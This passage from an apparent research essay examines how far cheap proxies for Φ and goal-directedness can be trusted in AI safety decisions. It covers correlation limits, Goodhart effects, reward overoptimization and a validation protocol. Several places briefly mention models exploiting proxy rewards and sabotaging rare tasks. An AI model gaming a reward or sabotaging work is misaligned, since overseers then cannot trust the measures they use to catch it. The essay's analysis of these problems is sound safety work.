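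The formula also limits what a researcher can learn by testing a new substitute against an old one. If a new measure correlates 0.8 with Φ*, and Φ* correlates 0.82 with peak Φ, the new measure's correlation with peak Φ could be as low as 0.31. The blog post *When is correlation transitive?* shows that the value to expect, knowing nothing else about how the three quantities are related, is the product of the two correlations, here about 0.66. A commenter illustrates this with friends who share a random 10% of their time, which means friends of friends share 1%.

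### Which way the error runs

A correlation doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, but the difference usually matters for safety decisions. If a team wants to release a model because it scored low on goal-directedness, the score needs to be an upper bound on the target measure, so that a low score implies a low value. If the score is only a lower bound, a high score can justify raising an alarm because it implies a high value, but a low score can't justify release.

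Whether a shortcut gives an upper or lower bound depends on the target's formula. If the target is the smallest value over many cases, as with cut-one, checking only some of them can overestimate it but not underestimate it. The reverse is true if the target is the largest value. MEG for an unknown goal and potential empowerment are both largest values, so a search that misses some goals or options can make a system look safer than it is.

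Nilsen and colleagues point out that the Φ of any group of units is a lower bound on the Φ of the most integrated group in the network. But if a researcher picks one group and estimates its Φ with cut-one, the error from picking the group lowers the result and the error from cut-one raises it, so the result is no longer an upper or lower bound.

The asymmetry is worse where φ jumps. At the tie described earlier, between four equally reliable units, ordinary estimates of φ are badly wrong. *The price of knowing how a network computes* reports that lower confidence bounds from 65,536 transitions still put φ above 0.31 bits in every dataset, on both sides of the jump. No upper bound could do as well, because no finite amount of data can rule out the exact tie for a network close enough to it. A valid upper bound would therefore usually have to be at least 1.13 bits, the value of φ at the tie,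 which is close to the maximum for any four-unit system.

Where no bound exists, a team can measure how often systems that score low on the substitute score high on the target. In the test by Nilsen and colleagues, low scores on most of the fast measures went with low peak Φ, which is the helpful direction, but the evidence comes only from random networks of up to six units. A high correlation doesn't ensure that misses are rare. If scores on the target and the substitute are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.82, about 60% of the systems in the top 1% on the target fall outside the top 1% on the substitute. To catch 95% of the systems in the top 1% on the target, the team would have to flag roughly the top 12% on the substitute.

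### Training or selecting on the substitute

All of this assumes that nobody chose or trained the systems for their scores. Once people do, the relationship between the proxy and the target tends to break down, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several mechanisms. The simplest, regressional Goodhart, happens whenever the proxy is imperfect. A high score is due partly to a high target value and partly to luck, so picking the highest scores also favors systems whose errors happened to raise their scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.

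If scores are normally distributed and the substitute has a correlation of 0.82 with the target, a system that scores three standard deviations above average on the substitute will, on average, be about 2.5 above average on the target. A researcher who knows the correlation can correct for this difference. Choosing among the top-scoring systems is a bigger problem, because within the top 1% by score the correlation with the target is only about 0.41.

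Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate. Selection pushes systems out of the range where anyone observed the relationship between the substitute and the original measure. Sometimes the relationship was always more complicated, but the deviation was too small to notice within that range. In other cases the relationship changes at some point, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge was designed for and the gauge starts to read too low. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Relying on the substitute for a large model trained to score highly on it means extrapolating in both size and score, because the model is bigger than the test systems and is pushed towards scores they never reached.

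How much harm selection does depends on the distribution of the errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. If both are normal, with variances a and b and a covariance of c, and a is greater than b, then for a high threshold m

E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The goal keeps rising as the threshold rises, even though its correlation with the proxy among the selected systems goes to zero. They call this case benign. It may not stay benign if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. In one of their examples, the error also tends to be larger when the goal is lower. As the threshold m rises, the average goal among systems scoring above it then shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b now sets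 how quickly large errors become rare. Doubling the threshold cuts the average goal to a quarter with b = 3 and to an eighth with b = 4. The average goal falls faster when large errors are rarer because, in this example, a huge error of a given size then requires an even lower goal.

Combining several substitutes could help, depending on how strongly they correlate with each other. If two substitutes each correlate 0.70 with the target and not at all with each other, their average correlates 0.99 with it, because their errors almost cancel. Averaging gains nothing if the two correlate perfectly with each other. The gain also depends on the errors behaving as they did before anyone optimised for the average.

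Training on a proxy can also weaken the link between the proxy and what it is meant to measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a proxy that rewards long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Training on it produces longer answers that are no better. The paper also warns that its results may not extrapolate to a model able to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Its own models were too weak to do this, but models have since become far more capable.

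### A reward for integrated information

Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026), in *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, trained language models on substitutes for Φ. They reduced each output token's internal representation to a few numbers and rounded each number to 0 or 1, so each token became the state of a tiny system of binary units. They counted how often each state followed each other state and used the resulting table as a transition probability matrix.

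They could calculate Φ only for three units or fewer, and rewarding it made little difference to the model. So they switched to a cheaper quantity from an early step of version 4.0, intrinsic information, which measures how strongly the present state picks out one particular next or previous state:

ii = p · log₂ (p / q)

Here p is the probability of the next state given the present one, and q is the next state's average probability over all present states. A similar formula applies to the previous state, and the reward was the sum of the two values.

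This formula contains no cut, so it leaves out integration. For the two units that copy each other, p is 1 and q is 1/4, which gives 2 bits. It also gives 2 bits for the two units that each copy themselves, although their integrated information is zero. Akbari and colleagues say that they kept only one of the two features the theory requires for consciousness. They used each quantity as a reward for three units, a size at which both can be calculated, but they report no test of how well one tracks the other.

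In the main experiment, Akbari and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, rewarding both correct answers and intrinsic information. Its answers became up to 31% shorter, and its accuracy on a standard maths test stayed at 89%. But on a set of hard science questions it got 23% right, compared with 40% for a model rewarded for accuracy alone and 17% before training. They acknowledge that over-optimising the reward lowered accuracy in some configurations.

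The researchers attribute the shorter answers to stronger links of cause and effect in the text, but errors in the transition table may also have contributed. If a state occurs only once, the table gives its successor a probability of 1, so a table built from little text makes the text look more deterministic than it is. In preliminary experiments on a smaller model, answers became about 60% shorter when each table was built from a single answer, over 30% shorter when it was built from all the answers to one prompt, and about 5% longer when it was built from a whole batch. This is what one would expect if the model were partly exploiting the estimation error, but the settings differed in other ways too, so this is only a suspicion. Nobody tracked Φ itself during this training, so we don't know how it changed.

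### Is integrated information a fair test case?

One reason to doubt the comparison with safety measures is that researchers disagree about what Φ should measure. Φ has changed with each version of integrated information theory, and Barrett and colleagues argue that it has no defined value for a brain. Some of the disagreement among its substitutes may therefore come from different ideas of integration rather than from a loss of accuracy with size. Goal-directedness has a similar problem, since Rajcic and Søgaard argue that any measure of it depends on the observer's model. But researchers can get a definite target by fixing that model, including its variables, whereas integrated information theory does not permit such a choice. The evidence that applies best to safety measures is therefore the test by Nilsen and colleagues, who fixed one version of Φ and one description of each network,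 while the disagreements between versions of Φ apply much less.

A second difference is that neuroscientists mostly record brains from outside, while a laboratory can read every weight of its own model, rerun it and change any activation. In one family of five-unit networks with two unrecorded units, recordings of any length reveal only the product of those two units' strengths, which leaves a third of φ undetermined. A single experiment that sets one of the unrecorded units is enough to determine it. Yet lack of access can't explain the weak results on toy systems. Nilsen and colleagues knew everything about their networks, and D1 still reached only 0.70 on the harder cases, even though it used the full transition table. MEG also requires access to the environment, which a laboratory lacks when that environment is the outside world.

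The most hopeful difference is that goal-directedness has observable consequences. If one model scores higher than another on a measure of how persistently it pursues goals, researchers can watch both at work to check, much as doctors checked PCI against what people reported. This works well for common behaviour, but the failures that matter most are rare. If a model sabotages one task in a million, finding ten cases takes about ten million tasks, and comparing twenty such models takes about 200 million. Researchers can study milder, more frequent failures instead, but they then have to infer from mild failures to serious ones, which raises a similar problem to inferring from small systems to large ones.

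Integrated information is probably harder to approximate than most measures. He and colleagues chose it as a "stress test" because behaviour doesn't determine it and because its value can change abruptly. MEG has neither problem when the goal is known, so a substitute for MEG could do much better than Φ* did, but nobody has tested this yet.

### A protocol for validating a substitute

The steps below combine the checks that worked in earlier cases with ways to avoid the failures.

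1. State the exact target, including its version and the chosen variables, and the decision that depends on it. Say how large an error would change the decision, and in which direction an error would do more harm.
2. Compute the target and the substitute on toy systems that differ in wiring, noise, type of unit and training. Include pairs built to fool the substitute, such as a single ring and a set of separate loops.
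3. Report the results separately for each size, with and without the easy cases. Check that the substitute beats a trivial predictor such as the number of units, and report how often a low score goes with a high target.
4. Before testing the next size up, write down the error you expect. If the prediction fails, don't extrapolate further.
5. Find the largest systems with a known answer, whether from a formula, a special family or brute force, and test the substitute there. Note how these systems differ from the ones you care about.
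6. On the full-sized systems, compute at least two substitutes that rest on different ideas. If their correlation is below the minimum that the toy results allow, stop relying on them until you know which one has failed.
7. Test a prediction about something observable at full size, and count enough cases to detect a failure of the prediction.
8. Keep the substitute out of training and model selection. If it has influenced either, repeat the validation on systems that the same process produced.
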